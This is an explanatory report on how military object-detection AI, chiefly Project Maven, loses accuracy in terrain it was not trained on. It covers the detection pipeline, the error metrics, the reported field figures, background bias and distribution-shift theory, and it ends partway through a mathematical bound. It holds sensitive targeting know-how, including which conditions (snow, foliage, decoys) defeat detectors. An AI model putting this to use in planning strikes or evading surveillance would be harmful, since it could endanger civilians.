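# Error rates of military satellite-image AI in terrain it was not trained on

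## From satellite image to possible target

Armed forces and intelligence agencies use machine learning to search satellite images for vehicles, missile launchers, aircraft and signs of unusual activity. Satellites deliver more imagery than analysts can look through, so software searches it first and analysts examine what the software marks. These marks are less useful the more often they are wrong.

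Developers measure accuracy before a system goes into use, on images that show certain places in certain seasons through a certain sensor, and the resulting figure applies only to those images. Van Etten (2018), in *You Only Look Twice*, tested a car detector on 23 scenes from Utah, all aerial photographs coarsened to match the sharpest commercial satellite images of the time. On a score from 0 to 1 that falls with missed cars and false alarms, the detector averaged 0.90. It scored 0.95 on a scene of central Salt Lake City and 0.67 on a scene of an automobile junkyard. A user who knew only the average would have greatly overestimated the detector's accuracy at the junkyard, even though that scene came from the same state as the rest. A military system may face a much larger change, from its training terrain (the landscapes in the images it learned from) to new terrain that those images did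 not include, such as a desert or a snow-covered forest.

### The path of one image

An optical satellite records sunlight reflected by the ground, so it needs daylight and a gap in the clouds. The detail in its images depends on the ground sample distance, which is the width of ground that one pixel covers. In 2018 this distance ranged from 30 centimetres for the sharpest commercial satellites to 3 or 4 metres for the company Planet's satellites. At 30 centimetres, a car is 10 to 15 pixels long.

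Van Etten tested how much this matters by making copies of the car images at thirteen pixel sizes and training a separate detector for each. The score was 0.92 at 15 centimetres, 0.87 at 60 centimetres and 0.27 at 3 metres, where a car fills about one pixel. Without retraining, the detector trained on 30-centimetre images lost accuracy quickly on coarser copies of the same scenes, and lost some on sharper copies too.

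Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) satellites send microwave pulses down at an angle, and software combines the echoes from successive points along the orbit into one image. Because SAR supplies its own illumination, at wavelengths that pass through cloud, it works at night and in overcast weather. Brightness in a radar image, unlike in a photograph, depends on how much of the pulse returns to the satellite. Calm water and smooth tarmac reflect the pulse away and appear dark. Metal corners return a strong echo, so a truck tends to show up as a cluster of bright points without a clear outline. A grainy pattern called speckle covers the whole scene, and tall objects seem to lean towards the sensor.

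A model trained on optical images is therefore of little use on radar images without retraining, and accuracy measured on one sensor does not carry over to the other. The US military uses both. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how Army units developed targeting software, quotes General Michael Kurilla listing both radar and video algorithms among the tools in one exercise.

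Software then corrects the raw recording. It converts the sensor's readings to a standard brightness scale, reduces the effect of haze in optical images, and uses a model of ground elevation to move each pixel to its proper place on the map. Any remaining errors stay in the image that the detector receives. For example, poor elevation data may leave a hillside several metres from its true position.

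The corrected image is too large for a detection network to process in one piece. Van Etten's example is a scene near the Panama Canal, 8 kilometres on each side with 50-centimetre pixels, or about 16,000 by 16,000 pixels. Networks of that period accepted inputs a few hundred pixels wide. Shrinking the image to fit does not work. When Van Etten reduced a picture of 4,000 by 4,000 pixels to 416 by 416, the network found none of its 1,142 cars. So the software cuts the image into tiles at full resolution, about 1,500 for the Panama scene, not counting overlap. Neighbouring tiles share 15% of their width, roughly 30 metres at that pixel size, so that a truck on the edge of one tile appears whole in the next.

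Each tile goes through a network trained on images in which people marked the objects by hand. Van Etten's network divides a tile into a grid of 26 by 26 cells and proposes five boxes for each cell. That makes 3,380 boxes per tile and about five million for the Panama scene, nearly all of which contain nothing of interest. For each box, the network gives a position, a size, a score for each class of object, and a confidence score between 0 and 1 for how strongly its output favours a real object there.

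A confidence of 0.8 means an 80% chance of being right only if the model is well calibrated, that is, if about 80% of its detections at that score are correct. Checking this requires images with known contents.

The threshold is the confidence score below which the software discards a box. On Van Etten's validation images, a threshold between 0.3 and 0.4 gave the best balance between missed objects and false alarms. Like the accuracy figure, this range applies to those images, and the best threshold for other images may be different.

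Several of the remaining boxes often surround the same vehicle, because neighbouring grid cells detect it or because it lies where two tiles overlap. The software converts all positions to coordinates in the full image. It then keeps the box with the highest confidence, deletes any others that overlap it by more than a set amount, and repeats this with the remaining box with the next-highest confidence. This filtering, called non-maximum suppression, can also delete a correct box when two vehicles are close together.

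The whole process is fast. On one graphics processor, Van Etten's software searched about 32 square kilometres a minute for vehicles. At that rate, sixteen processors could keep up with WorldView-3, a commercial satellite that can photograph up to 680,000 square kilometres a day.

The remaining detections go to an analyst as marks on an image or a map, and each mark is only a possible target until the analyst reviews it. The Maven Smart System, the US military's main platform for this work, highlights images for intelligence analysts to review. According to Probasco, the platform then carries the result to the people who choose targets, to the units that fire, and back to analysts who examine the damage. The handover takes little effort. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) recounts a public demonstration by Cameron Stanley, the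 head of the Pentagon's AI office, in which "left click, right click, left click" produced a detection that then moved into a workflow for planning a strike.

### Object, anomaly and change detectors

The network described so far is an object detector. It takes a single image and returns boxes with class names, such as "truck" or "aircraft", and it can name only the classes in its training data. If the image shows a type of launcher that was not in those data, the detector will return either no box or a box with the wrong name. It may also put a box around a look-alike, a harmless object or land feature that resembles the target. When Van Etten trained one network on vehicles, buildings and airports together, it marked stretches of highway as runways. To correct this, Van Etten ran two networks, one on tiles 200 metres wide for vehicles and buildings and another on tiles 2,500 metres wide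 for airports.

An anomaly detector does not need examples of the objects it is used to find. It compares each pixel or patch of an image with a statistical model of the normal background, which developers build from the rest of that image or from an archive of earlier ones. It then scores how far each pixel or patch differs from the background, but does not identify what is there. A camouflaged vehicle in an empty field may score high, but so may a burnt patch of grass or a new metal roof.

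News reports use the word "anomaly" more loosely. Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA's Whitworth Says* describes algorithms that analysts use to find anomalies in satellite images. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery and makes maps for the US military and government, is responsible for those algorithms. Its web page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* mostly describes object recognition, though it also mentions directing analysts to "abnormal or significant activity". The word "anomaly" in a press report is therefore weak evidence about which kind of detector is in use.

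A change detector compares two or more images of the same place from different dates and returns a map of the differences. Simple versions subtract one image from the other, while more complex ones learn from pairs of images in which people have marked the changes that matter. Both need the images to line up closely, because a shift of a pixel or two makes roof edges look like changes. Shadows, crops and snow also change between dates for non-military reasons.

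NGA already relies on such tools. Its deputy director told Congress that change detection, feature extraction and pattern recognition together do about 30% of basic analytic work (Markham, 2026, *Testimony of Mr. Brett Markham*). In July 2026 the agency sought commercial AI that could detect geographic changes worldwide (Vance, 2026, *NGA Launches CSO Seeking AI-Powered Global Foundation GEOINT Change Detection Solutions*).

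### How to count the errors

To measure an object detector's errors, testers compare its boxes with boxes that people have drawn around the real objects. Two boxes usually count as a match if the area they share is at least half the area they cover together.

This rule is strict for small objects. Suppose a car's true box is 10 pixels square, or 3 metres at 30 centimetres per pixel. A predicted box of the same size, shifted 4 pixels to one side, shares 60 pixels with the true box, and together they cover 140. The resulting score of 0.43 is too low to count as a match, so an offset of 1.2 metres means that a car the system found is recorded as both a false alarm and a miss. Van Etten lowered the requirement for cars to 0.25 for this reason, so the car scores above are not comparable with scores under the usual rule.

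Once the boxes are matched, three counts describe the result: correct detections, false alarms and missed objects. The standard measures follow from them.

- Recall is the share of real objects that the system finds: correct detections divided by all real objects.
- Precision is the share of alarms that are correct: correct detections divided by all alarms.
- F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). It is high only when both are high. Van Etten's scores are F1 scores.
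- False alarms per square kilometre is the number of wrong detections divided by the area searched.

Suppose an image of 64 square kilometres contains 100 real vehicles and the system raises 120 alarms, of which 80 are correct. Recall is 80 out of 100, or 80%. Precision is 80 out of 120, or 67%. F1 is 0.73. The 40 false alarms come to about 0.6 per square kilometre. Precision depends partly on the area searched, because emptier land can produce as many false alarms but fewer correct ones.

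Moving the threshold changes all of these numbers, even if the model stays the same. The middle row below is the example just given, and the other two rows are invented to show the usual pattern.

| Threshold | Alarms | Correct | False | Missed | Recall | Precision | F1 | False alarms per km² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 180 | 90 | 90 | 10 | 90% | 50% | 0.64 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 120 | 80 | 40 | 20 | 80% | 67% | 0.73 | 0.6 |
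| 0.7 | 55 | 50 | 5 | 50 | 50% | 91% | 0.65 | 0.08 |

At the low threshold, the system misses 10 vehicles and raises 90 false alarms. At the high threshold, it misses 50 vehicles and raises 5 false alarms. The two settings have almost equal F1 scores, but an analyst would find them very different to use. Someone searching for a single missile launcher might accept the low threshold, because a miss could be disastrous and people can dismiss false alarms. The high threshold would probably suit an analyst who has only a few minutes to check a long list.

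Researchers often avoid choosing a threshold by reporting average precision (AP). They rank all detections by confidence, lower the threshold step by step, and plot precision against recall. AP is the area under the resulting curve, with a maximum of 1. The three rows in the table give a rough estimate. Precision is 0.91 over the first 0.5 of recall, 0.67 over the next 0.3 and 0.50 over the next 0.1, and it counts as zero over the last 0.1, which the system never reaches. Multiplying each precision by the width of its recall range and adding the results gives an AP of about 0.70.

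AP50 is AP calculated with a required box overlap of at least 0.5. Some papers average AP over this and stricter overlap requirements, which gives lower numbers for the same detector. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP across object classes. These measures are useful for comparing models, but a military user works at a single confidence threshold, and AP does not give the number of misses or false alarms at that threshold.

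"Accuracy" is a poor term for how well a system finds targets. Its textbook meaning is the share of all decisions that are correct, including correct decisions that nothing is there, and a satellite image has no natural number of those. Dividing the 64 square kilometres into squares 20 metres wide gives 160,000 squares. If every vehicle and every false alarm falls in its own square, the system in the example is wrong about 60 squares and has an accuracy of 99.96%, while a program that never raises an alarm is wrong about 100 and has an accuracy of 99.94%. Smaller squares would push both figures closer to 100%.

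People also use "accuracy" to mean recall, precision, or the share of detected objects that are classified correctly. It can also mean how close the number of detections is to the true number of objects. In Van Etten's tests, the number of detections averaged 95% of the true number of cars, which sounds better than an F1 of 0.90. But a count can be right while many boxes are wrong, because each false alarm offsets a missed car. If a press report gives Maven's accuracy as one percentage without explaining how it was measured, the figure could be any of these.

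### Maven and who runs it

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to detect, tag and track objects in footage from drones, aircraft and satellites. Two programmes now carry the name. NGA Maven, which NGA took over in January 2023, detects objects in imagery and passes the detections to other platforms. Palantir's Maven Smart System software combines such detections with other data and supports the steps from finding a target to striking it. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps refined it in the Scarlet Dragon exercises. NGA Maven had more than 30,000 active users in March 2026, according to Markham. The Maven Smart System had over 100,000 users by September, up from about 50,000 in January, according to a Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026).

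Reports that Maven was to leave NGA in 2026 are correct for the Maven Smart System. In a memo of 9 March, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the transfer of its administration and oversight from NGA to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which the Pentagon renamed the Super Intelligence Office in November. That office runs the platform as of late 2026, although the Pentagon declined to confirm who directs the programme (Vincent, 2026, *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*).

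NGA Maven appears to have stayed where it was. Katrina Manson, a journalist who has written a book on the project, told DefenseScoop that, as the memo was worded, nothing would change for NGA Maven, but that this needed checking (*Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2*, 2026). Five weeks after the memo, the agency's director, Lt. Gen. Michele Bredenkamp, told Congress that NGA analysts were using Maven's computer vision to detect objects (*Testimony of Lt. Gen Michele H. Bredenkamp*, 2026).

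Both programmes use more than one model, so neither has a single error rate. Probasco found that at least 21 companies helped build the Maven Smart System, and that its users can choose which algorithms to apply to their data. The algorithms also change. Soldiers told Probasco's team that they had noticed one performing worse as the weather shifted, and had worked with the developers to improve it. A percentage reported for Maven therefore applies to one version of one algorithm, on the images it had at the time.

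## Accuracy reported from military use

Few figures for Maven's accuracy are public, and most come from one reporter, Katrina Manson, who covered the programme for Bloomberg and then wrote *Project Maven* (2026), a history based on hundreds of interviews. Outsiders have little to check the book against. Kraus (2026) points out in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* that Maven's budget is secret and that the programme has for years been exempt from journalists' requests under the Freedom of Information Act.

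Many of the figures also come from operations rather than controlled tests. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Project Maven until late 2021, pushed the military to use minimally tested software in ongoing wars. He argued that this was the only way to improve the software, according to Manson (2026) in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, a book excerpt. In a war, nobody has a full list of what is on the ground. Analysts can judge whether an alarm is right, which gives an estimate of precision. Recall is much harder to estimate, because analysts also miss some of the objects that the software misses.

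### Drone video in Somalia and Afghanistan

Maven began with drone video. Kraus dates its first training on satellite photographs to 2020, so the earliest accuracy figures are for drone video, which is filmed from far lower than a satellite and at many frames a second.

The Project Maven team sent its first algorithms to a base at Baladogle in Somalia in 2017. The algorithms examined each video frame separately and could detect an object in one frame but miss it in the next, so the labels on the screen flickered. They also marked far more than the analysts wanted, and the analysts soon stopped using them, Manson told Hendrix (2026) in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*. The team then sent someone familiar with the work of watching drone video, who persuaded the analysts to try again and helped them adjust the display. During a live raid, an algorithm marked a person hiding in bushes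 whom none of the analysts had seen.

Even so, more than half of the detections in Somalia were wrong, according to Kraus, so precision was below 50%. This is one of the few reported figures with a fairly clear meaning. Neither it nor the story of the person in the bushes, a single success, shows how many people and vehicles the software missed.

In December 2017, analysts in the Middle East used Maven's algorithms on video from a small ScanEagle drone. Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017) reports that the software identified people, cars and types of building correctly about 60% of the time a few days into the trial, and about 80% after just over a week and several software updates. If these percentages are precision, the software did much better there than in Somalia. They could also be the share of detected objects that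 it named correctly, which would leave out false alarms on empty ground.

The terrain caused some of the errors. The Economist's review of Manson's book, *The AI that transformed American warfare* (2026), reports that early algorithms labelled clouds as flying school buses, and that in Afghanistan in 2018 the software mistook trees for people and rocks for buildings. The number of such false alarms depends on how many trees and rocks the camera passes over.

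The review gives an example of the software's later improvement. Just before a drone strike, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view. When the team ran Maven on the same video, it detected the man in less than a second. But the team already knew the video showed a man. A fair comparison would also count how often the software marked people in footage that had none.

### From dry ground to jungle

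The same review gives the best-known figures on terrain, putting the models' success rate at 70% in Afghanistan, where people on foot appeared against dusty yellow ground, and at 30% in the Philippines, where the background was dense green jungle. Manson gave a similar account in The Wire China's *Katrina Manson on How AI is Changing the Nature of War* (2026), putting accuracy in the Philippines at 30% or lower. Neither account gives a date for the comparison, but it was probably before 2022, because Manson says that models trained in the desert and in the Philippines later failed in Ukraine.

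The practical effect depends on whether the percentages measure precision or recall. If they measure precision, analysts went from having to dismiss three alarms in ten to having to dismiss seven, which is tedious, but they can see the false alarms. If they measure recall, the software went from missing three people in ten to missing seven, and nothing on the screen would show this.

Manson told The Wire China that both the objects and the background were different in the Philippines. The 40-point fall therefore combines the effects of new objects and new terrain, and the public accounts don't contain enough information to separate them.

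The comparison in the review probably used drone video, and almost certainly not satellite images. Seen from above, a person is about half a metre wide, which is less than two pixels in a 30-centimetre satellite image and too little for any detector to reliably pick out someone on foot. The comparison is good evidence that a military model can lose much of its accuracy in a new place, but it does not show how much a satellite-based vehicle detector would lose between the same two countries.

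### Soldiers and software

Manson told Hendrix about visiting the 18th Airborne Corps in about 2023 for an unclassified demonstration of the Maven Smart System. Bloomberg later reported that the corps's soldiers could correctly identify a tank 84% of the time, while Maven was closer to 60% and fell to 30% in snow (relayed in York, 2024, *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields*).

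The soldiers got about one tank in six wrong. Their score is valuable because it gives a human baseline for judging the algorithms. Manson told The Wire China that the Maven team had struggled to judge them without one.

It is much less clear how the corps arrived at these numbers. York writes that the soldiers used "various types of imaging data", which could include radar and infrared as well as ordinary photographs. York does not explain whether the software had the same images, whether the soldiers had a time limit, or how many tanks there were. With 25 tanks, the scores would be 21 for the soldiers and 15 for Maven, a gap that could arise by chance, whereas the same percentage gap with 250 tanks could not. The snow figure is even less reliable if only a few of the images showed snow. Three correct answers out of ten, for example, would be consistent with a true rate anywhere between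 about 7% and 65%.

"Identify" is also ambiguous. Testers might show people and software small images that each contain a vehicle and ask which vehicles are tanks, or they might show them whole scenes and ask them to find every tank. The first test is easier to run with soldiers, but it cannot measure false alarms on empty fields.

Retellings of Bloomberg's report differ on when Maven performed worst. York gives the 30% figure for snow. The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026) also lists snow among the conditions that hinder Maven, along with dense foliage and decoys, but gives a figure of below 30% for desert terrain such as western Iraq, where weather can change the landscape abruptly. York's version fits better with Manson's later interviews, which describe algorithms that became good enough in desert conditions and then failed in snow. The Independent may have merged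 two passages, or Bloomberg's sources may have described poor results in both settings.

### Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is the most important case for satellite imagery. After Russia invaded in February 2022, the US European Command set up a targeting cell with help from the 18th Airborne Corps. Manson says in Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, that the cell's algorithms were not adapted "to Ukraine or to snow or to tanks".

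Manson told The Wire China that detection scores had fallen to between 10% and 30%. The algorithms could not recognise tanks, or objects in snow. They also could not tell an intact tank from one with its turret blown off, so analysts could not use them for battle damage assessment (judging what a strike has destroyed).

The low scores in Ukraine were only partly due to terrain. Snow changes the background and hides the outlines and tracks that help a vehicle stand out, but a model trained on few images of tanks would probably do badly on tanks in a desert too. The task was also harder, because a missing turret is a small detail in a satellite image, and a model can learn to use it only if someone has labelled wrecked tanks separately.

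The team responded by gathering more satellite images, including pictures of the long line of Russian tanks on the road to Kyiv. It sent the images to its suppliers, including Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, and pressed them to retrain the algorithms overnight. Manson told The Wire China that scores "started to come back up", but that took time. Manson gave no figure for the recovery.

"Overnight" probably refers only to the computing, since people also have to label the images. Training a single algorithm might take 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to The Economist's review. The suppliers most likely fine-tuned existing models, which means they continued training them on a smaller set of new pictures. Labelling had already been a problem for Maven. The team first used volunteers from the armed services, whose work was inconsistent and who sometimes scrawled expletives on the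 images, and then moved to commercial firms, with mixed results. Poor labels harm both training and testing, because testers measure accuracy by comparing a model's output with the labels.

The convoy conveniently provided many examples of known vehicle types, but they were all lined up on a road at the end of winter. A model retrained mainly on such images might do well on the next convoy and still miss a tank parked under trees in June. If the team also used images of the convoy to measure how far accuracy had recovered, the new scores would have been too high.

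The review reports that in 2021 and 2022 the team also cut its algorithms from more than 1,500 to about two dozen for use in Ukraine. It does not give the criteria for the cut, so the reduction does not show that the dropped algorithms failed a test on Ukrainian terrain. According to Kraus, Maven already had algorithms for text, security cameras and footage from blimps by 2018, and many of these would have had no use in a search of satellite images.

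By May 2022 the corps was regularly passing "points of interest" to Ukraine, a term chosen to avoid the word "target". According to Kraus, it passed 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest. These numbers show that the system had become useful, but they do not measure its accuracy. The corps chose what to pass on, and a large count could come from a precise detector or from a poor one with many analysts checking its output.

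The only figure for errors after the retraining comes from The Economist's review, which says Maven was still producing ten incorrect detections per square kilometre assessed long after its deployment in Ukraine. At that rate, the 64-square-kilometre image in the earlier worked example would have 640 false alarms, about 16 times as many as the example's invented system produces. The review does not date the figure or name the sensor, the objects or the confidence threshold.

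The 60% that Bloomberg reported for tanks is probably the share of tanks Maven recognised in images known to contain them, rather than its precision in ordinary searches. If it were precision, the ten false alarms per square kilometre would be 40% of all alarms, and Maven would also have made 15 correct detections in every square kilometre. A convoy or a crowded depot might contain that many military vehicles, but farmland and forest would not. This comparison would not hold if the two figures came from very different versions of the software. If the 60% is a recognition rate, it is of very little use for estimating the number of false alarms in a search.

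### What the figures have in common

The table lists each reported figure, the sensor used, and what the figure most likely means. "Probably" marks an inference from the task or the date.

| Place and date | Sensor | Objects | Reported figure | Likely measure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somalia, from 2017 | Drone video | People and vehicles | More than half of detections wrong | Precision below 50% | Kraus |
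| Middle East, December 2017 | Drone video | People, cars, types of building | About 60%, then about 80% | Precision or correct naming | Government Executive |
| Afghanistan, undated | Probably drone video | Probably people | 70% | Unclear | *The AI that transformed American warfare* |
| Philippines, probably before 2022 | Probably drone video | People, perhaps others | 30% or lower | Unclear | The Wire China |
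| 18th Airborne Corps, published 2024 | Various types of imagery | Tanks | Soldiers 84%, Maven about 60%, Maven in snow 30% | Probably recall or correct naming | York |
| Ukraine, early 2022 | Probably satellite | Tanks and other objects | 10% to 30% before retraining | Unclear | The Wire China |
| Ukraine, later | Not stated | Not stated | Ten wrong detections per km² | False alarms per km² | *The AI that transformed American warfare* |

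No row gives both recall and false alarms for the same model on the same images, and an analyst would need both to know how far to trust the model. No row includes a sample size. The rows also cannot be compared to show progress over time, because the sensor, the objects and probably the measure differ from row to row.

In Ukraine, Maven's software supplied images that were "off by as much as 50 meters", according to Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Warfare Is Already Here*, a University of Texas commentary on Manson's book. This seems to be an error of position rather than detection. A detector can correctly identify a tank but give coordinates that are 50 metres out, which is dangerous if civilians are nearby.

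Five of the seven rows rely on Manson's book and interviews, and a sixth relies on the Bloomberg report, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Only the 2017 Middle East figures come from elsewhere. Kraus praises the book's neutrality but wonders whether the project's leaders sometimes gave Manson a curated view. The leaders might have had reasons to stress the early failures, since these make the later improvement look larger.

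Some independent evidence supports the general pattern, though not the numbers. Besides the soldiers who saw an algorithm perform worse as the weather changed, Probasco describes operators who switched algorithms off when they noticed a loss of accuracy. The Air Force has also disclosed that one of its targeting models was right 25% of the time while its stated confidence was 90%, according to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*.

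Better figures almost certainly exist inside the programme. NGA was responsible for producing the computer-vision models under a 2022 arrangement, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Probasco found that MORSE Corporation had a contract to test the software continuously as developers updated it, but left out the details of the system because the military still uses it.

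The newer figures that officials have given Manson measure speed. An NGA official said computer vision had raised the number of targets the United States could hit from under 100 a day to 1,000, and that large language models had since raised it to 5,000. These figures do not show the error rate, because they could be the same whether one detection in ten was wrong or one in two, provided that people or other software removed the errors in time.

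All the accuracy figures in the table are for American systems. NATO acquired its own version of the Maven Smart System in 2025, but the American results would apply to it only if it used the same models on similar images. The figures do not indicate the error rates of systems that other armed forces have built.

The most recent public assessment concerns algorithms trained to recognise Chinese ships. In June 2026 Manson told The Wire China that, despite the enormous amount of data collected, "accuracy is not where anyone would want it to be". The US military began a large effort in 2023 to collect images of Chinese vessels and train algorithms to recognise them. The developers later showed General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, an algorithm that could identify a Chinese destroyer. Some of these algorithms run on video from small drone boats, where a splash of seawater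 on the only lens can interrupt tracking.

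## Why accuracy falls in new terrain

In Ukraine, Maven's algorithms had to handle snow, tanks and a European landscape at the same time, so the military figures cannot show how much each affected accuracy. Public experiments can change one condition at a time. Learning theory helps explain why training a model on labelled images from one place guarantees so little about its accuracy in another.

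### What a detector learns

During training, software compares a network's output on each image with the boxes that people drew around vehicles, then adjusts millions of numerical weights to reduce the error. Any pattern of pixels that separates vehicles from background in the training images will lower the error, so the network may learn to rely on the vehicle's outline, its contrast with the ground, its shadow or the road beneath it.

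A dark green army truck 7 metres long and 2.5 metres wide covers about 23 by 8 pixels in an optical image with 30-centimetre pixels. On sand under a clear sky, it appears as a dark, sharp-edged rectangle on a bright, even surface, with a shadow along one side and perhaps a pair of tracks leading up to it. A network trained on many such images can do well by picking out small dark rectangles with shadows.

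In snow, the truck's visibility depends on when the snow fell. If the truck arrived afterwards, it stands out even more than it did on sand, and its tracks are obvious. If the snow fell on top of it, the roof is as white as the ground and the tracks are covered. Under a cloudy sky, the truck also casts no clear shadow, so all that shows is a faint hump about the size of a truck.

When a truck is under trees, branches hide parts of it, and the rest is dark green against dark green leaves. Its shadow merges with the trees' shadows. Its length and width are visible only if enough of its outline shows through the gaps.

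The truck's real size and shape are the same in all three places, but they are hard to learn from so few pixels. A network that can use contrast and shadow during training may never learn to rely on size and shape.

*Nordic Vehicle Dataset (NVD)* (Mokayed, Sozos and colleagues, 2023) describes the problem in drone video of cars in northern Sweden, with snow up to 15 centimetres deep. It reports that snow hides many of the features that detectors need, and that in low light even people find snow-covered cars hard to spot from the air. Each pixel in the video covered a width of 11 to 22 centimetres on the ground, so a satellite image with 30-centimetre pixels would show the same cars in less detail.

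Radar images also change with the surroundings, but for different physical reasons. *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents drone radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle on sandstone, on bare soil, in woodland, at a factory and in a city. The researchers compared images of one sport utility vehicle across these scenes. At the factory, buildings and roadside trees could block the radar pulse and weaken the vehicle's echo. In the woodland, nearby trees appeared to lean over the vehicle in the image and added their own echoes.

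### Reliance on the background

It often makes sense for a detector to use an object's surroundings to identify it. *Context-Aware Aerial Object Detection* (2024) points out that objects in aerial images mostly lie on one plane and have stable relationships with what is around them. A small bright rectangle on a road is probably a car, while the same rectangle on a roof is probably an air-conditioning unit. The road cue fails when vehicles leave the road, as military vehicles often do. *Quantifying Context Bias in Domain Adaptation for Object Detection* (2024) gives one example in which a standard detector found three of four vehicles in a simulated driving scene, but only one after the researchers masked the road.

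Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, measured how well a network can identify vehicles from the surrounding ground alone, using two sets of radar images. The older set, MSTAR, dates from the 1990s and shows ten types of military vehicle, mostly on grass. Modern networks name about 99% of them correctly. Shaya blanked out the middle of every image, including the vehicle, and trained a network on the narrow frame of ground that was left. It still named the missing vehicle correctly 73% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. On the other set, ATRNet-STAR, the figure was 63%, compared with 2.5% for guessing. This is probably because the radar recorded each vehicle many times on the same patch of ground, so the patch alone identifies the vehicle.

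Shaya then trained networks on the sandstone and bare-soil scenes and tested them in the factory, city and woodland. The table gives the share of vehicles the networks named correctly.

| Part of the image used | Held-out images from the training scenes | New scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Ground only | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Square around the vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |

In the new scenes, the network was more accurate without the outer background, so the background was causing some of its errors. But removing it recovered only 8 of the 74 points lost. Trees and buildings that changed the vehicle's own echo probably caused part of the remaining loss. The experiment may also understate the background's role, because the square was 80 pixels wide and the typical vehicle's box was only 45, so about two-thirds of the "vehicle only" image was still ground.

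These networks were given an easier task than detection in a satellite search, because every image contained a vehicle and the network only had to identify its type. The test therefore did not measure false alarms on empty land.

More radar data did not remove the problem. Shaya repeated the tests with SARATR-X, a network that its developers had first trained on about 180,000 radar images. It relied on the ground more than a network first trained on ordinary photographs did, and correctly identified only 16.8% of vehicles in the new scenes. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) reports that most standard methods for breaking the link between object and background also failed almost completely on synthetic images that tied types of car to urban, highway, rural or off-road settings.

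### What belongs to the terrain

A move to new terrain usually changes several things in the image, and some of them have little to do with the land.

| Cause | Typical effect | Part of the terrain? |
|---|---|---|
| Ground, plants and buildings | A dark truck stands out on sand but not in forest | Yes |
| Cover | Branches or walls hide part of a vehicle | Yes |
| Look-alikes | Boulders, haystacks or sheds resemble vehicles | Yes |
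| Season and weather | Snow removes contrast and fills in tracks | Partly: climate makes snow more or less likely |
| Haze and dust | Edges and colours fade | Partly: dry ground produces dust |
| Type and condition of object | A different army's tanks, new camouflage, wrecks | No |
| Sun angle | Shadows lengthen or shrink | No: it depends on latitude, date and time |
| Viewing angle and resolution | Walls come into view and pixels widen | No: they depend on the satellite and its position |

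Sun angle can matter a great deal, even when the land is the same. At noon in Kyiv, the sun is about 63 degrees above the horizon in late June and 16 degrees in late December. A truck 3 metres tall casts a shadow about 1.5 metres long in June, or 5 pixels in an image with 30-centimetre pixels. In December the shadow is more than 10 metres long, or 35 pixels, which is longer than the truck itself.

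Viewing angle often changes in a crisis, when users take the first image available instead of waiting for a satellite to pass overhead. After Hurricane Maria, for example, the first clear, sharp public image of San Juan came from a satellite looking 51.9 degrees from straight down (Weir, Lindenbaum and colleagues, 2019, *SpaceNet MVOI*).

Accuracy can fall because the objects are different, even when the landscape is the same. Van Etten (2018), in *Satellite Imagery Multiscale Rapid Detection with Windowed Networks*, trained aircraft detectors on images that contained only airliners. Some of the detectors did badly on the small private planes that also appeared in the test images. They would probably have done badly on such planes at the airports in the training images too.

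The cause of the errors affects how developers can fix them. If a model fails in Ukraine because of low winter sun, it will also fail in low winter sun at home, where images are easy to collect and label. If it fails because of a local type of farm building, only images that contain such buildings will help.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the statistics of the training data and those of the data met in use. To describe it precisely, let x be a small patch of an image and y its correct label: 1 if the patch contains a military vehicle and 0 if it does not. The joint distribution p(x, y) gives the probability of meeting a certain patch with a certain label. It can be split in two ways:

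p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y|x) = p(y) × p(x|y)

Here p(x) describes how common each kind of patch is, and p(y) describes how common vehicles are. p(y|x) is the probability that a patch with a given appearance contains a vehicle, and p(x|y) describes what patches with or without vehicles look like. The terms p(x), p(y) and p(y|x) can each change between the training terrain and the new terrain.

- A change in p(x), or covariate shift, means that different patches appear. A model trained on sand meets snow-covered fields. A snowy field without vehicles is still a field without vehicles, so the correct answers have not changed, but the model has had no practice on such patches.
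- A change in p(y), or label shift, means that vehicles become rarer or more common. A depot might have one in every 50 patches, and open farmland one in every 50,000.
- A change in p(y|x), or concept shift, means that patches with the same appearance now have different correct labels. Suppose that only the army uses a certain heavy truck in the training terrain, while farmers also drive it in the new terrain. The images look alike, but many of the trucks are no longer military. Inflatable decoys have the same effect.

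Moves to new terrain usually combine these kinds of change. *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (2017) notes that two sets of data can differ in their images, in the rule that links images to labels, or in both. The kinds of change are also mathematically linked. If vehicles become rarer but look the same as before, an ambiguous patch is less likely to contain one, so a change in p(y) also changes p(y|x).

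Analysts can use unlabelled images from the new terrain to detect a change in p(x), the distribution of images, but they need labels or other information to learn that farmers there have bought the same model of truck the army uses.

### A bound on the new error

In 2010, six researchers published the best-known mathematical statement about how far error can rise after a shift. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved that, for a model that sorts inputs into two classes,

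new error ≤ old error + ½ d + λ

Old error is the share of patches the model mislabels in the training terrain, and new error is the share it mislabels in the new terrain.

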